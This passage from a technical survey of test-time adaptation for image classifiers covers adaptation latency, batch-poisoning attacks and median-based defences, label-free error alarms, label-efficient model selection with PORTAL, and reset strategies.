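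Most of the delay comes from the update. Tent's prediction was only 1.2 milliseconds late, but the update that followed took another 56 milliseconds. An operator with a second processor could update a copy of the model there and swap it in later. SQRL would take much longer, nearly six seconds per batch if the 60 passes that Naik and colleagues allowed ran at Tent's speed.

Sreeram and colleagues also tested the effect of stopping adaptation early. They allowed one second of extra computation for each type of corruption and then froze the model in its current state. Tent was right 32.1% of the time while adapting but only 0.1% after the freeze, when it processed nearly 98% of the batches. They attribute the drop to normalisation statistics based on too few batches. SHOT-IM, a method that kept the training statistics, stayed at 32.2%. To make a model safe, an operator who switches adaptation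 off must therefore also restore the original statistics.

### Manipulated inputs

When a method computes statistics from a batch, anyone who controls part of the batch can influence the predictions for the rest. Clipping and other corrections that treat each output separately don't have this weakness.

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured the damage on corrupted images. When 40 of the 200 small images in a batch were malicious, the error rate on the benign images rose from 14.9% to 31.0%. With larger photographs and 20 malicious images per batch, an attacker could make the model assign a chosen wrong label to a chosen benign image 97.8% of the time.

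These results assume an attacker who knows the model, the adaptation method, and the other images in the batch and their labels. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that such assumptions overstate the danger. They tested attackers with no access to the benign inputs and found adaptation methods more robust than earlier work had suggested. Park and colleagues' figures are best treated as a worst case.

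Park and colleagues' defence replaces the mean in the normalisation layer with the median. If nine activations are 3 and a tenth is 103, the mean is 13 but the median is still 3. As long as unmanipulated values are in the majority, the median stays within their range. Using the median cut the success rate of forced labels from 97.8% to 0.4%, and the error rate on small images under attack from 31.0% to 22.3%. Without an attack, it raised the error rate from 66.6% to 69.6% on the photographs but only from 14.9% to 15.2% on the small images. Mixing the batch statistics with those from training reduced the success rate of forced labels to 11.0%.

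Estimates of class shares have a similar weakness, since someone who submits many cases can change the estimate for everyone.

Learned bounds offer limited protection against an attacker who knows them. If heart rates must lie between 40 and 100, an attacker who can manipulate the model's input might change a prediction from 95 to 45 without breaking the rule. The bounds usefully limit the error to 60 beats per minute, but checking them would not reveal it. When the output is a label, rules may not limit the harm at all, because a wrong label can satisfy every rule.

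Park and colleagues found something similar with filters that exclude uncertain inputs from adaptation. The model's predictions on the malicious images were confident, so most of the images passed. They made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. Keeping the bounds secret may slow an attacker down, but a better defence is to have people check a random sample of outputs, including those that break no rule, because an attacker can't predict which outputs they will check.

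### Monitoring errors without labels

Schirmer and colleagues' alarm estimates a model's error rate from its uncertainty. It flags a prediction if the model's top probability is below a threshold. The error rate is then

flagged share − share flagged but correct + share unflagged but wrong

The operator can observe only the first of these on new data. The alarm replaces the other two with a figure from labelled calibration data, using the assumption that correct but flagged predictions become more common only if unflagged errors make up for it. This gives a lower bound:

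new error rate ≥ share of new predictions flagged − share of calibration predictions flagged but correct

If the model flags 40% of new predictions, and 9% of the calibration predictions were flagged but correct, the new error rate is at least 31%. The alarm goes off when this lower bound, minus a margin for sampling error, exceeds the original error rate, plus its own margin, by more than a set tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues used a tolerance of five percentage points and limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20%.

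Adaptation changes how confident a model is, so the program reruns each updated model on 1,000 labelled calibration examples and chooses a new threshold. This probably explains why the alarm also detected the collapse caused by Tent's high learning rate. A collapsed model gets nearly all the calibration examples wrong as well, so the new threshold flags almost everything, regardless of the model's confidence.

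The alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method on photographs with strong noise. It did not go off on ordinary photographs, or on satellite images where errors increased but stayed within the tolerance. For methods that adapt only the network's last layer, it failed under severe shifts when it relied on uncertainty, but worked when it used an input's distance from the typical example of its class instead.

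The alarm can be slow because it tracks the average error since the start. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, and the limit is 15%. Even with perfect knowledge of the errors, the average would take another 143 batches to pass the limit. Restarting the monitor every day would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. An attack that produces confident errors might also escape notice.

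### Buying a few labels

An alarm indicates that the adapted model is doing worse than the original did on the old data, but the original might do even worse on the current data. On the most severe corruptions in the 75-condition study, Tent's error rate was about 19%, which could set off an alarm, but returning to the original model would have raised it to 44%.

Comparing the adapted and unadapted models without labels is unreliable. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) tested scores for choosing between settings without labels. On one set of real images, adaptation did harm, but these scores failed to select the unadapted model.

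Zhang and colleagues' program, PORTAL, instead requests a few labels to choose between the original model and one or more corrected versions. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Run every version and record its predictions before seeing any labels.
2. Set aside some of the inputs for possible labelling. The chosen version will handle the rest.
3. Group the inputs by the versions' predictions. One group might contain all the images that the original labels "dog" and the adapted version labels "horse".
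4. Request a label where it is most likely to change the choice, and update the estimated accuracy of every version.
5. Stop when the remaining labels can't change the choice, or when the possible gain is worth less than the cost of a label.

Labels are useful only where the versions disagree. Suppose two versions disagree in only one group, where six labels favour the original and two favour the alternative. If the budget allows four more labels, the alternative can at best tie, so PORTAL stops and keeps the original.

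For two versions, the expected gain from any further labels is at most

[√(d² + s²) − d] / 2

where d is the leader's estimated advantage and s is the uncertainty of that estimate, expressed as a standard deviation. If both are five percentage points, more labels can improve expected accuracy by only about one point.

The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled inputs in the same group have the same mix of correct answers. If the labelled inputs are unrepresentative, more labels can increase PORTAL's confidence in the wrong choice.

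With PACS images sorted by class, PORTAL was right 51.3% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the version that was always adapted and 50.9% for the original. Its main benefit there was avoiding harm. Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler selection rules on three streams, using a different corrected version for each. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the original model, in percentage points:

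| Stream | Correction always on | Correction selected by labels |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS (photographs from several collections) | −11.3 | −0.4 |
| PACS | −5.8 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-C | +1.4 | +0.6 |

Choosing when to apply the correction helped when the correction was often harmful. On ImageNet-C, where the correction usually helped, always applying it would have been better. PORTAL was also slightly less accurate than a good fixed correction on small corrupted images (79.3% against 79.7%), but it used only about 612 labels, while a simpler selector used 7,065 for similar accuracy.

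Labels can't always show which of two closely matched versions is better. In one comparison, even 75 labels left a 24% to 39% chance of choosing the worse version. Old labels can also mislead. When Zhang and colleagues abruptly reversed which version was right, PORTAL relied on its past evidence and requested no new labels, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving older labels less weight raised accuracy to 67.7%. This is a reason for operators to keep collecting occasional labels even when the choice seems settled.

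### Resets and fallbacks

The simplest remedy for drift is to restore the original parameters, but doing so after every batch discards anything useful the model has learned. RDumb, a 2023 method, restores them at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 batches. Lim and colleagues found that this raised ROID's accuracy on the hard stream from 12.5% to 15.4% but lowered it slightly on the other two streams.

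Their own method resets when the predictions in a batch are more concentrated on a few classes than usual. It restores the layers nearest the output first, because errors tend to begin there, and restores more layers when the concentration is greater. A penalty also pulls important parameters towards their earlier average values, so a reset loses less. ROID's accuracy rose to 22.2% on the hard stream and by one to three points on the others.

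Concentrated predictions may mean that one class dominates the batch rather than that the model has collapsed. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always distinguish the two, but report that unnecessary resets did little harm and even improved accuracy. Hwang and colleagues instead store one input for each class and regularly reclassify them. A healthy model gives these inputs many different labels, whatever is in the current batch. If too many receive the same label, the program restores the original model. In 100 runs on foggy photographs, recent methods collapsed up to two thirds of the time, while Hwang and colleagues' method never did.

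Another way to limit drift is to make large changes less likely. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) starts from a probability distribution over the model's parameters, centred on their trained values. New inputs then have to outweigh the evidence from training before the parameters move far. This also slows adaptation when a large change is necessary.

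An operator who wants to fall back on the original output needs an untouched copy of the model, including its normalisation statistics. The original output may break the rules, which is acceptable if the rules are only learned guides to likely errors. If a violation could cause an accident, the operator should withhold the output or hand the case to a person. The original output must also be available in time. Running both models on every input makes it available immediately, but the second prediction often requires too much computation for small devices, as Sreeram and colleagues note.
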